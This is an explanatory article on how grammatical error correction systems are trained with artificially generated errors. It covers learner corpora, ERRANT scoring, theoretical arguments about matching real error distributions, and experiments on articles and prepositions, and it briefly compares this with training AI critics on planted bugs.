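# Artificial errors in grammatical error correction and what they show about training AI critics

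## What grammatical error correction is and why it trains on artificial errors

Grammatical error correction (GEC) is the task of correcting the language errors in a sentence without changing its meaning. Most of the research concerns English written by learners. Given the sentence "Travel by bus is exspensive, bored and annoying", a GEC program should return "Travelling by bus is expensive, boring and annoying". *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019) uses this example in its report on a competition that drew 24 research teams. An ordinary spellchecker would find only "exspensive", because "Travel" and "bored" are correctly spelled words that are wrong only in the context of this sentence.

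In their survey *Grammatical Error Correction*, Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) call the task's name something of a misnomer, because the task also covers spelling, punctuation and badly chosen words. In practice, an error is whatever the people who corrected the test texts marked as one. They usually make the smallest change that yields a correct sentence, but they often have a choice. For example, "I like kiss you" can become "I like kissing you" or "I like to kiss you". In grammatical error detection, an easier related task, a program only has to mark the wrong words.

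The first useful programs, in the 2000s, relied mostly on hand-written rules. Later ones used a separate classifier for each common kind of error, for instance one that chose between "a", "the" and nothing in front of every noun phrase. Most programs since then treat the job as translation from incorrect English into correct English. Like translation programs, they learn from pairs of sentences, in this case an incorrect sentence and its correct version. Training adjusts the program so that, given the incorrect sentence, it is more likely to produce the correct one. General-purpose language models can now correct a learner's sentence on request, but nearly all the research on artificial errors concerns programs built only to correct grammar.

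### The shortage of corrected text

The best pairs come from learner corpora, which are collections of texts by language learners that people have corrected. Four of these supply most of the data for English experiments. The BEA-2019 competition's corpus has 34,308 training sentences, all from learners who submitted their writing to the online practice site Write & Improve. Its test set also includes essays by British and American students from the LOCNESS collection. The FCE corpus (28,350 training sentences) contains answers from the First Certificate in English, a Cambridge exam at upper-intermediate level. NUCLE (57,151 sentences) contains essays by undergraduates at the National University of Singapore. Lang-8 is far larger, at about 1.04 million sentences, but members of a language-learning website corrected one another's writing and left many errors uncorrected.

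The BEA-2019 training set has about 629,000 words and punctuation marks, roughly seven novels, which is very little for a modern neural network. The best systems depend on millions or billions of words. More corrected text exists, but researchers can't use all of it. The Cambridge Learner Corpus, of which FCE is the public part, has 29 million words but is proprietary. EFCAMDAT has 57 million corrected words from an online language school, but its corrections have gaps because teachers were marking for their students, and correcting every error may dishearten a beginner.

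Newer releases are similar in scale. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *CUP&A Public Research Dataset Releases* lists a Write & Improve corpus from 2024 whose final essay versions total 762,000 words from 766 learners. Less data is available in other languages. Stahlberg and Kumar (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Low-resource Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, had 19,200 training examples for German, 10,100 for Spanish, 7,100 for Romanian and 5,000 for Russian.

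Correct text, by contrast, is almost free, and damaging a sentence is much easier than repairing one. So researchers take a correct sentence from a newspaper or Wikipedia, use a program to put an error into it, and keep the original as the correction. Errors made this way are called artificial errors, and their supply has no practical limit. One team in the 2019 competition used 100 million artificial sentences, about 86 for every human-corrected sentence in the four corpora together.

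A program trained this way learns to correct the kinds of errors it has seen. If those errors are all transposed letters, it learns little more than spellchecking. For about two decades, researchers have tested how closely artificial errors must resemble learners' own, but they have no agreed way to judge a set of artificial sentences by inspecting it. Bryant and colleagues describe this as an open problem in their survey. Nearly everybody instead trains a program on the artificial data and scores the program on real learner text.

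### How researchers score a program

Scoring starts from edits, the individual changes that turn one sentence into another. A scorer compares the program's edits with those of a human annotator. An edit that matches the annotator's is a true positive (TP), an edit that the annotator did not make is a false positive (FP), and an annotator's edit that the program missed is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of the program's edits that were right, and recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the program found:

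P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The last of these, F0.5, combines the other two and gives precision more weight, on the view that a writing aid does more harm by changing correct English than by missing an error. Suppose a text contains 40 errors and a program makes 20 changes, 10 of them right. Its precision is 10/20 = 0.50 and its recall is 10/40 = 0.25, so its F0.5 is about 0.42. A program that makes 80 changes and gets 20 right swaps these figures, with precision 0.25 and recall 0.50, and scores only 0.28. Researchers usually multiply the scores by 100 and report 42 and 28.

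These scores penalize a program twice when it finds an error but corrects it differently from the annotator. If the learner wrote "I often look at TV" and the annotator changed "look at" to "watch", a program that changes it to "see" gets a false positive and a false negative. Having more annotators reduces this effect, because the scorer can use whichever annotator's corrections give the program the highest score. The BEA-2019 test set has five annotators and the FCE test set has one, so a program's score on the first is a poor guide to its score on the second.

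Scores also depend on the scorer. An older competition, CoNLL-2014, tested systems on 50 essays by 25 South-East Asian undergraduates and used a scorer called MaxMatch. On those essays, the Cambridge team's output scores 37.3 with MaxMatch and 34.0 with the newer scorer that the 2019 competition adopted. That gap is as large as many of the differences between kinds of training data, so scores can only be compared safely within one experiment.

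### Sorting errors into types

The newer scorer is part of ERRANT, a tool introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017). ERRANT extracts the edits between two versions of a sentence and labels each with an error type. It first aligns the words of the two versions, giving preference to pairs that share a part of speech or dictionary form, and treats the stretches that differ as edits. About 50 hand-written rules then assign each edit a type. The type depends on the learner's word as well as the correction, because the same correction can fix different errors. "He iss asleep now", "He has asleep now", "He was asleep now" and "He are asleep now" all need "is", but ERRANT labels the errors as spelling, verb choice, verb tense and subject-verb agreement, respectively.

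ERRANT has 25 main error types. It also records whether a word was missing, unnecessary or needed replacing, which gives 55 valid combinations. Bryant, Felice and Briscoe illustrated the tool with the sentence "He only can look at the TV in the night" and its correction "He can only watch TV at night". ERRANT finds five edits there: a word-order error ("only can"), a wrong verb ("look at"), a wrong preposition ("in") and two unnecessary determiners (both instances of "the"). To check the labels, the developers asked five GEC researchers to judge 200 of them. On average, the judges rated 86.3% good, 10.0% acceptable and 3.7% bad.

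The labels do not depend on who corrected the text, so they can be used to compare corpora. The organisers of the 2019 competition ran ERRANT over all four. The table gives some of the shares they found, as percentages of all edits. Its last row gives the number of edits per token (word or punctuation mark).

| Error type | BEA-2019 (training set) | FCE | NUCLE | Lang-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 17.2 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
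| Determiner | 11.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Preposition | 9.8 | 11.2 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Verb tense | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Noun number | 4.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Spelling | 3.7 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Other (no type fits) | 12.8 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| Edits per 100 tokens | 10.1 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 11.8 |

Some of these differences come from the learners and some from the annotators. Bryant and colleagues suspect that noun-number errors make up a large share of NUCLE partly because an earlier competition had singled them out, which led annotators to look for them. The "other" row shows that in two of the four corpora a quarter of all edits fit none of the named types, so two sets of errors can have very similar ERRANT shares and still contain quite different mistakes.

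### Four ways for an error to be realistic

When researchers call artificial errors realistic, they may mean that the errors resemble real ones in their kinds, the proportions of each kind, their overall rate, or their placement. Together, these four properties make up the error distribution.

The simplest problem with artificial errors is that they may leave out kinds of error that learners make. A learner may write "There were a lot of sheeps", but a generator that only deletes and swaps letters will produce that error rarely and only by accident. Stahlberg and Kumar, who give this example, complain that many common methods of making artificial errors cover only a small part of the range of errors that a GEC program has to handle.

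A generator can produce every kind of error and still get the proportions wrong. Spelling accounts for 3.7% of the errors in the BEA-2019 training set and 9.6% in FCE, and punctuation for 17.2% and 9.7%. White and Rozovskaya (2020), in *A Comparative Study of Synthetic Data Generation Methods for Grammatical Error Correction*, identify these two types as the notable differences between otherwise similar corpora. Since both corpora contain real learner errors, there is no single learner distribution for a generator to copy. Artificial errors can only be realistic for a particular group of writers, and a generator that matches exam candidates will be somewhat off for users of a practice website.

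Rate is how often errors occur overall, whatever their kind. By the count in the table, the Singapore students needed fewer than 4 edits per 100 tokens and the other writers about 10 or more. One of the two generators that White and Rozovskaya compared alters 15% of the words, a figure its designers chose to imitate learner text. (That is a share of words, whereas one edit in the table may cover several.)

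Placement is the easiest property to overlook. In "look at the TV in the night", the learner put "the" in front of "night", quite possibly because "in the morning" is correct English. A program that inserts "the" at random might write "the he can only watch TV at night", which hardly any learner would. ERRANT labels both errors as unnecessary determiners, so a generator could match the kinds, proportions and rate of learners' errors exactly and still put errors where no learner makes them. Stahlberg and Kumar had a mild form of this problem when they copied the proportions of error types from real learner text but assigned the types to sentences at random. Some sentences were assigned a type they could not contain, such as a conjunction error in a sentence without a conjunction.

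### Planted errors and AI critics

Training AI critics involves the same shortage and much the same remedy. An AI critic is a model trained to find and describe flaws in another model's output or its own. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained one at OpenAI called CriticGPT, which reads a question and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply, then comments on the bugs. AI output is plentiful, but many answers contain no serious flaw, and when one does, human raters may fail to spot it or to judge whether a critic's obscure complaint is justified. So the team paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and write down what they had done. Each planted bug therefore had a known answer, as each artificial grammar error does. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were more severe on average than the model's natural errors,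 and harder for people to catch. This raises the question of whether a critic trained on planted bugs will find natural ones. GEC researchers have been asking the same question about learners' errors, through a longer series of experiments. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small language models to notice planted mistakes in their own reasoning. On Sudoku puzzles, one of them flagged 94% of the planted mistakes but only 8% of the mistakes that the same model, trained without planted errors, had made unprompted.

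## Why training errors should resemble real ones according to theory

The usual argument for realistic errors rests on a general result about machine learning. A program that does well on a large enough sample of training examples will do nearly as well on new ones if they come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible example is as likely to turn up in use as it was in training. This result doesn't cover a program that trains on invented errors and then corrects learners' essays. Rozovskaya and Roth (2010) brought the argument into GEC in *Training Paradigms for Correcting Errors in Grammar and Usage*. They concluded, among other things, that the share of errors in the training data should be close to the share in the text to be corrected.

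Losing a guarantee is not the same as failing, though, and a further body of theory deals with how much a program can lose.

### A limit on the damage

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a word is wrong. Their result therefore fits error detection directly and correction only by analogy. Let h be a program, ε_art(h) the share of decisions it gets wrong on artificial data, and ε_real(h) the share it gets wrong on learners' writing. Then:

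ε_real(h) ≤ ε_art(h) + ½d + λ

Here d is a distance between artificial and real text. Any two programs that the training method could have produced disagree with each other at some rate on artificial text and at some rate on real text, and d is twice the largest gap between these rates across all such pairs. If one pair disagrees on 2% of artificial words and 9% of real ones, ½d is at least 0.07. Differences between the texts that could never affect a program's decisions don't increase d.

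Nobody can check every pair, but researchers can approximate the distance without corrected text by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The better it does, the greater the distance. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews. They trained programs to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews of one type of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. Programs trained on products whose reviews were more distant from clothing reviews made more mistakes.

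The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error any single program could achieve on both kinds of text. It is large when the two contradict each other. Suppose a generator makes errors by inserting "the" into British newspaper text, so that "in the hospital" always counts as a mistake for "in hospital". An American student writes "in the hospital" correctly, and no program can be right about both texts unless it can tell the writers apart. Estimating λ takes corrected real text, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone who had enough of that would not need the other data. They assumed λ was negligible for their reviews.

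The formula sets an upper limit on error, so a high value does not show that a program will do badly. For book and DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above one half, which is worse than tossing a coin, but the programs did better than that. The formula also weights all decisions equally, which suits GEC poorly because most words are already correct. Rozovskaya, Roth and Sammons (2017), in *Adapting to Learner Errors with Minimal Supervision*, found that learners in the FCE corpus got verb agreement wrong about 1.4% of the time. A program that never changes a verb therefore has an error rate of about 1.4%, and the formula guarantees a lower rate only if its three terms add up to less than 0.014. Because d is a single number, it also does not show whether the artificial errors occur at the wrong rate, leave out a kind of error, or appear in the wrong places.

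A second result concerns training on a mixture of scarce real data and plentiful but less relevant data. Past a certain amount of real data, the less relevant data does more harm than good, however much of it there is. In one worked case, with a simple classifier based on 1,600 words and word pairs, this limit was about 3,130 real examples. The limit rises with the program's capacity under the same formula, so it would be far higher for a large neural network.

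### Correction as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to treat the four kinds of mismatch separately. Let s be what the writer wrote and c a candidate for what is correct. Then:

p(c | s) = p(c) × p(s | c) / p(s)

A program comparing candidate corrections of the same written sentence can ignore p(s), which is the same for all of them. So each correction's probability is proportional to p(c) × p(s | c).

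The first factor, p(c), is the probability of c as a piece of correct English, and a program can learn it from ordinary text. The second, p(s | c), describes the error process. It is the probability that someone who should have written c writes s instead, and a program can learn it only from learners' writing. Rozovskaya and colleagues tabulated it for common prepositions in a confusion matrix, which shows, for each correct preposition, how often learners write it and each alternative. Where "on" is correct, FCE learners write "on" 85.2% of the time, "in" 7.6% and "by" 0.2%.

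These figures affect which corrections a program should make. When a learner has written "on", there is an 81.7% chance that "on" is right and a 13.9% chance that it should be "in", before considering the context. The odds of "in" against "on" are therefore about 0.17 to 1. If the surrounding words are ten times as common around "in" as around "on", the odds rise to 1.7 to 1, and the program should change "on" to "in". When a learner has written "by", the chance that it should be "in" is only 1.3%. Even if the surrounding words are ten times as common around "in" as around "by", the odds of "in" are only about 0.14 to 1, and the program should leave "by" alone.

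An artificial error generator turns a correct sentence c into a sentence s with probability q(s | c). A program trained on its output learns to reverse that process, so with enough data the program's probabilities become proportional to p(c) × q(s | c), with the generator's error probabilities in place of the learners'. p(c) can be somewhat off too, because the clean text seldom comes from learners. Rozovskaya and Roth found that "the" fills 29.1% of the places for an article in Wikipedia but 20.1% in corrected essays by Russian speakers.

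### What each mismatch does to the odds

Take the rate first. If r is the share of words that are errors, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular word is one:

odds of error = r / (1 − r) × p(word and context | error) / p(word and context | correct)

If a generator makes the right errors in the right places, but too many of them, only the factor r / (1 − r) changes, where r is the error rate. This factor is 0.333 at a training rate of 25% and 0.053 at a real rate of 5%, so the program's odds of an error are about 6.3 times too high for every word. When the program reports a 70% chance of an error, the true chance is about 27%.

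Because the factor is the same everywhere, the program still ranks words correctly from most to least suspicious. Its developers can correct for the mismatch by raising the threshold, the estimated probability above which the program changes a word. If it should change a word only when an error is more likely than not, the threshold should be 86%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a related theorem for decisions between two classes. The theorem gives the proportion of training examples in each class that leads an ordinary learning method to the best decisions when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

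Wrong proportions skew the estimated odds in the same way, with a separate factor for each kind of error. FCE and the BEA-2019 training set have almost the same overall error rate but different shares of spelling and punctuation errors. On BEA-2019 text, a program that learned the FCE proportions would overestimate the odds of a spelling error by a factor of about 2.5 and nearly halve those of a punctuation error. Correcting both requires a separate threshold for each kind, which is possible if the program reports the kind of each possible error.

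If a kind of error never appears in training, q(s | c) is zero for it. Suppose a generator never writes "look at" in place of "watch". The program then sees "look at" only where it is correct, and learns that the probability of changing it to "watch" is zero in every context. Zero times any constant is still zero, so lowering the threshold adds corrections of other kinds but none of this one. A form like "sheeps" may not occur in the training data at all, in which case Bayes' rule gives no answer and the program has to extrapolate from similar cases, perhaps from "foots" and "feet". Real networks seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so they may catch some errors by extrapolating, but experiments are needed to find out how many.

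Unrealistic placement of errors is the hardest problem to repair, because it distorts the odds by a different amount in each context. Suppose learners wrongly add "the" in 10% of the places where "school" should stand alone, but in only 0.1% of the places where "Paris" should. If a generator adds it 1% of the time before either noun, the program's odds that "the" is an error will be about ten times too low for "the school" and ten times too high for "the Paris". Fixing this would take a separate threshold for each context, and anyone who knew those thresholds could have built a realistic generator.

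Putting errors in the wrong places should do the most harm where both versions are plausible English. "She went to the school" is sometimes correct and sometimes a learner's error, so the decision depends heavily on how often learners make that error, which is the figure the generator got wrong. By contrast, "the Paris" is so rare in correct English that p(c) almost determines the decision by itself, and inflated odds do little harm.

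### Why an exact copy may not be the best training data

The argument so far depends on unlimited data. With a limited amount, an exact copy of learners' errors contains very few examples of the rare ones. The FCE training essays have 1,829 places where "on" is correct, and at a rate of 0.2%, "by" would replace it in only about four. Errors of all kinds are also rare, so at the learners' own error rate the writer's word is nearly always right, and a program trained on such data learns to change almost nothing. Rozovskaya and colleagues call this error sparsity, and they remedy it by inflating the error rate while keeping the relative frequency of each confusion.

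Statisticians in other fields have faced the same problem. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warned that a standard method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events such as wars. Tomz, King and Zeng (2003), in *ReLogit*, described a cheaper way to study them, in which researchers collect data on every war and a tiny fraction of the peaceful cases, then correct the estimates for the unequal sampling. This can save as much as 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. The correction does the same job as the threshold in GEC.

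A generator could in principle run until even the rarest confusion had thousands of examples. But training time is limited, and a perfect copy spends most of it on common cases. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, illustrate the problem with an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. Suppose the error on each topic falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of hours spent on it. A student with 100 hours who spends a share q of them on European history has an expected error proportional to

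0.9 / (100q) + 0.1 / (100(1 − q))

With q = 0.9, the error is 0.020. At that point, another hour of Chinese history would reduce the error nine times as much as another hour of European history, so the student should shift some time to Chinese history. The best split is 75 to 25, which lowers the error by 20%, to 0.016.

In general, if error falls as 1/n^α with n training examples, the best share of training data for a topic that makes up a share p of the test is proportional to p^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1 this is the square root of p. Applied to the BEA-2019 figures, the rule would reduce the ratio of punctuation to spelling errors from 4.6 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. That assumes the two are equally hard and that practice on one doesn't help with the other, which is doubtful for many pairs of grammar errors. The gain is smaller when error falls more slowly, and with α = ½ it is only about 3% in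 the exam example. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that with three or more unrelated topics, matching the test proportions is almost never the best choice. They then trained a small language model to chain together simple functions, some common and some rare. When they replaced 30% of the matched training data with data that covered all the functions evenly, the model reached the same error with about 40% as much data.

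Others have found that mismatch can help for different reasons. *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (González and Abu-Mostafa, 2015) showed that it can improve results whatever function the program is trying to learn. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) showed that, even with the best efficient learning method for each training distribution, some problems can be learned from a different distribution but not from the test distribution. The gains therefore don't always come from making up for a poor method. This result assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, on which cryptography depends). The proof puts the information needed to solve a problem in a few inputs that ordinary sampling almost never reaches, and the paper leaves open whether more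 natural examples exist. It shows that matching is not always best, but gives little evidence about grammar.

The result on proportions is more relevant to GEC, but it covers only changes in each topic's share. In Medvedev and colleagues' model, the questions on each topic are the same in training and in the test. The result therefore supports giving rare errors a larger share of the training data, but not adding errors that learners don't make or putting real kinds of error in the wrong places.

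### Predictions that experiments can test

If the odds argument is right, two programs trained on the same errors at rates of 5% and 25% should differ in precision and recall, because the second will make more changes. Once developers tune each program's threshold on real text, the two should reach similar F0.5 scores. If the higher rate still gives a better score after tuning, the program probably needed more examples of errors.

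If the training data leave out a kind of error, the model should have low recall for that kind, which ERRANT can measure separately, and changing the decision threshold should not fix this. Proportions should matter less than coverage, so adding the missing kind should help even if its share of the training errors is far from its share of learners' errors. With little training data, a more even mix of errors than learners make may work better than one that matches theirs. Coverage does not guarantee success, since the reasoning models that Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained missed most of their own mistakes even though the planted ones covered them well.

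The theory predicts that a system trained on randomly placed errors will do worse than one trained on realistically placed errors, and that neither tuning the threshold nor adding any amount of artificial data will close the gap. The gap should be widest for articles and prepositions, where the wrong word often makes a plausible sentence, and narrowest for misspellings that are not English words. Adding corrected learner text to the training data should narrow the gap, because learners made those errors themselves. Realistic artificial errors should therefore matter most to researchers with the least real data.

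## Controlled experiments on single kinds of error

Articles, prepositions and verb endings suit experiments on artificial errors because each allows only a few possible mistakes. An English noun phrase, for example, can have "the", "a" or "an", or no article. A researcher can therefore count how often learners confuse each pair, make the same swaps in correct text, and vary the rate of swaps while keeping everything else fixed.

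In an early study, *Automatic error detection in the Japanese learners' English spoken data* (2003), Izumi, Uchimoto and colleagues tried to detect eight kinds of error using a limited supply of transcribed speech by Japanese learners. They put artificial article mistakes into sentences from the same corpus and added these to the training data, and detection improved. It is hard to conclude much from this because, as Rozovskaya and Roth pointed out, the proportion of added mistakes is unclear, and the improvement may have come simply from having more training data.

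### Replacing real errors with artificial ones

A cleaner test replaces real errors with artificial ones and keeps the amount of data the same. Foster and Andersen ran such a test in *GenERRate* (2009). Their program, GenERRate, inserts errors into correct sentences, using a list of errors and the share of the total that each should make up. The listed errors can include turning plural nouns into singular ones, deleting a determiner or moving an adverb one place to the left. Entries can also limit a change to places with particular parts of speech on either side.

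Foster and Andersen extracted about 13,000 error patterns, with their frequencies, from the Cambridge Learner Corpus. They then used GenERRate to insert these errors into the corrected versions of the learners' own sentences, so the real and artificial errors appeared in the same underlying text. They trained a simple classifier to judge whether a whole sentence was correct. Each training set had about 438,000 correct and 454,000 faulty sentences, and only the source of the faulty sentences differed. The test set had about 89,000 sentences, roughly half of them faulty.

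| Faulty sentences in training | Accuracy (%) | Faulty sentences caught (%) | Correct sentences accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 61.3 | 42.6 | 80.8 |
| Artificial errors | 55.1 | 30.7 | 80.5 |
| Half of each | 60.0 | 38.2 | 82.7 |

A program that labelled every sentence faulty would have scored 51.0%. The classifier's gain over that baseline was about 60% smaller when it was trained on artificial errors than on real ones. Nearly all the loss came from missed errors, as the theory predicts when training data leave out some kinds of error. Foster and Andersen found several such gaps. Their artificial data lacked the misspellings that recur in learners' writing. GenERRate could not imitate confusions between mass and count nouns, because its part-of-speech labels did not distinguish the two. It also made no tense errors, because changing "She walked home" to "She walks home"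 leaves a grammatical sentence. Foster and Andersen did not score each kind of error separately, so this explanation rests on their reading of the data.

Using half of each recovered most of the loss, and they took this as a sign that artificial errors could supplement real ones. But they did not train a classifier on the real half alone, so we can't tell how much the artificial half added, if anything.

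Their other experiment seems to show that realistic errors help a lot. An older generator had inserted four kinds of error in equal numbers. Foster and Andersen listed 89 errors from 200 sentences of transcribed learner speech and used GenERRate to insert those errors into sentences from the British National Corpus. Accuracy on other sentences from the same learners rose from 39.8% to 52.4%.

However, the test set contained 4,095 faulty sentences and only 310 correct ones, so a program that labelled every sentence faulty would have scored 93%. The new classifier caught more faulty sentences (51.6%, up from 37.0%) but accepted fewer correct ones (63.2%, down from 76.8%). With both groups weighted equally, average accuracy rises only from 56.9% to 57.4%. The realistic errors mostly made the classifier more likely to label any sentence faulty, and a lower threshold might have had the same effect.

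### Four ways to add article errors

Rozovskaya and Roth (2010) varied the artificial errors more systematically. They used essays by speakers of Chinese, Czech and Russian, three languages without articles. Native English speakers corrected the essays and found 158 article errors in 1,713 places for the Chinese speakers, 102 in 1,061 for the Czech speakers and 224 in 2,146 for the Russian speakers.

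The program was an article classifier that used the three words on each side of the article, their parts of speech and the main noun. The researchers trained it on two million examples from Wikipedia and averaged the results over three such samples.

In clean text, the writer's article is always correct, so a classifier that saw it during training would learn to copy it and never correct anything. A classifier trained on clean text therefore has to predict the article from context alone. Its predictions matched Wikipedia 87.1% of the time, but learners get about 90% of their articles right, so using its prediction every time would add more errors than it removed. Rozovskaya and Roth changed the writer's article only when the classifier's confidence passed a threshold, which they set using held-out learner text. When the training data contains errors, the classifier can see the writer's article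 and learn how much weight to give it.

Rozovskaya and Roth added errors in four ways. The simplest replaced each article, with a fixed probability between 5% and 18%, with one of the other two options at random. Two methods changed how often each article appeared in the Wikipedia text to resemble its frequency in the learners' essays, either as written or as corrected. The most detailed method copied how often learners made each kind of article error. For example, Czech speakers left out "the" 14% of the time when they needed it, so the generator deleted 14% of the uses of "the" in Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct articles after each program had finished. It combines the two frequency methods, as Rozovskaya and Roth did, because the two methods gave such similar results.

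| Training data | Chinese | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (essays left unchanged) | 92.03 | 90.88 | 90.03 |
| Clean text | 91.85 | 91.82 | 90.62 |
| Random errors | 92.57 | 92.22 | 91.25 |
| Learners' article frequencies | 92.67 | 92.00 | 91.52 |
| Learners' confusions | 92.31 | 92.15 | 91.63 |

Training on every kind of artificial error worked better than training on clean text in all three groups. On the Chinese essays, the program trained on clean text did slightly worse than leaving them uncorrected.

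Rozovskaya and Roth also concluded that the best methods use statistics from learners, but the table gives little support for this. On the Chinese essays, the best informed method scored 0.10 points higher than random errors, or about two decisions. On the Czech essays, random errors did better by less than one decision. The gap on the Russian essays was 0.38 points, or about eight decisions. All these counts are slightly too high because the researchers left out articles close to a misspelling or next to another error.

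The paper reports no significance test. Even the Russian gap would pass a standard one only if there were no more than about a dozen places where one program was right and the other wrong. Each row gives only the best result from several settings. There were six settings for random errors and eight in total for the article-frequency methods, which did best on the Chinese essays. The paper does not say whether the researchers chose the best settings on separate text. They suggested that the Czech result differed because 102 errors were too few for reliable statistics, which is plausible, but the other two groups had only 158 and 224.

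There is better evidence that training with errors works better than training without them. Models trained with random errors made about 12 more correct decisions on the Chinese essays than models trained on clean text, 4 more on the Czech and 14 more on the Russian.

The result is less surprising given the errors the random method makes. Wikipedia has no article in 61.4% of the relevant places, so about 61% of random swaps insert an unnecessary article. Another 20% or so delete a needed one, and 19% confuse "a" with "the". Among the Chinese speakers' errors, the corresponding shares are 57%, 36% and 7%. Because the only options are "a", "the" and no article, random errors include every confusion that learners make, in proportions not wildly different from theirs. The experiment therefore showed that imperfect proportions did little measurable harm. It did not test placement, because none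 of the four methods considered the surrounding words when deciding where to put an error.

The evidence is also mixed on the other conclusion, that the share of errors in training should be close to the share in the essays. The best rate for random errors closely matched the natural rate only for Chinese, at 10% against 9.2%. It was 18% against 9.6% for Czech and 14% against 10.4% for Russian.

### Raising the error rate

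In 2017, Rozovskaya and colleagues returned to the question with much larger test sets. They used confusion matrices from the FCE corpus to put errors into text from Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. A program trained on errors at the learners' natural rate corrected only about 55 of the 750 preposition errors in the test essays, and it proposed fewer than 100 changes in all. The cause was error sparsity, meaning that training data that copy the learners' rate contain too few wrong words.

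Their remedy was error inflation. For each correct word c, the generator multiplies the probability of leaving c alone by a constant C, which is less than 1. It then shares out the freed probability among the errors in proportion to how common they already were. With p(s | c) again standing for the learners' probabilities, the new ones are:

p′(c | c) = C × p(c | c)

p′(s | c) = p(s | c) × (1 − C × p(c | c)) / (1 − p(c | c)), for every wrong word s

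With C at 0.8, the generator keeps "on" in 68.2% of the places where it is correct, while learners use it in 85.2%. The error rate for "on" therefore rises from 14.8% to 31.8%, a factor of 2.15. The chance of replacing "on" with "in" rises from 7.6% to 16.4%, and the chance of replacing it with "by" rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. "In" remains 38 times as likely as "by". Over all prepositions, the error rate rises from 7.2% to 25.8%.

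The method preserves the relative frequencies of errors only among those that share a correct word. Learners get "of" wrong 2.6% of the time, and inflation raises this rate to 22.1%, a factor of 8.5. "On" was almost six times as error-prone as "of" before inflation, but less than one and a half times afterwards. Inflation therefore also makes the mix of errors more even, which, according to the theory, should help when some kinds are rare. The experiment can't separate the effect of the more even mix from that of the higher error rate.

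The next table compares three versions of the same learning method. The scores are precision, recall and F1, which weights the two equally. The confusion matrices come from a tenth of the FCE training essays, about 40,000 words.

| Error kind and training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, clean text | 26.7 | 36.8 | 31.0 |
| Articles, natural error rate | 43.9 | 15.7 | 23.1 |
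| Articles, inflated rate | 28.7 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| Prepositions, clean text | 26.1 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Prepositions, natural error rate | 56.1 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Prepositions, inflated rate | 31.3 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Verb agreement, clean text | 36.4 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Verb agreement, natural error rate | 48.3 | 30.7 | 37.5 |
| Verb agreement, inflated rate | 33.0 | 73.0 | 45.5 |

Inflated errors gave a higher F1 than clean text on all three kinds of error, and Rozovskaya and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant. Whether inflation also beats the natural rate depends on the score. Recalculated as F0.5, the results favor the natural rate on articles (32.3 against 30.6) and verb agreement (43.3 against 37.1), and inflation only on prepositions (28.9 against 24.1). This comparison is slightly unfair to inflation, because the researchers tuned C on development data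 and reported F1, and less inflation might have done better on F0.5.

The rise in recall and fall in precision fit the odds argument. Rozovskaya and colleagues describe tuning C but not tuning a separate threshold for the natural-rate programs, so their comparison doesn't test whether a threshold would have made up for the low error rate.

In another experiment, they built a second kind of classifier, a simple probabilistic one, from counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text. They replaced its priors, the probabilities of each correction before the context is considered, with ones from the confusion matrix. This applies the odds calculation directly, without artificial errors. It raised F1 from 33.6 to 35.2 on articles, from 28.2 to 30.7 on prepositions and from 37.0 to 39.2 on verb agreement. These classifiers used the natural error rates and still did not make too few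 corrections. Inflating error rates may therefore be necessary only for learning methods that rely too heavily on the writer's word.

Scores this low are partly due to the FCE annotators giving only one answer for each place, when English often allows several prepositions. Rozovskaya and colleagues looked at 200 cases where the top choice of the program trained on artificial errors differed from the annotator's. In about 14% of them, at least two of the program's three highest-ranked choices were acceptable.

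### Clean text and learner text compared

Rozovskaya and colleagues also measured how much each kind of data contributes to correcting preposition errors. The table gives F1 scores for the classifier that learned from artificial errors. Scores in the top row come from training on corrected learner text alone, and those in the first column come from training on clean text alone. The rest come from training on clean text with artificial errors based on the learner text.

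| Clean examples | No learner examples | 3,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.6 | 26.7 |
| 1 million | 22.0 | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| 5 million | 24.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| 13 million | 26.4 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

Training on 32,000 real examples of corrected prepositions worked slightly better than training on 13 million prepositions from clean text, so each corrected preposition was about as useful as 400 clean ones. The real corrections also matched 5 million clean examples with artificial errors added. Training on artificial errors beat both real corrections and clean text only when it used 13 million examples.

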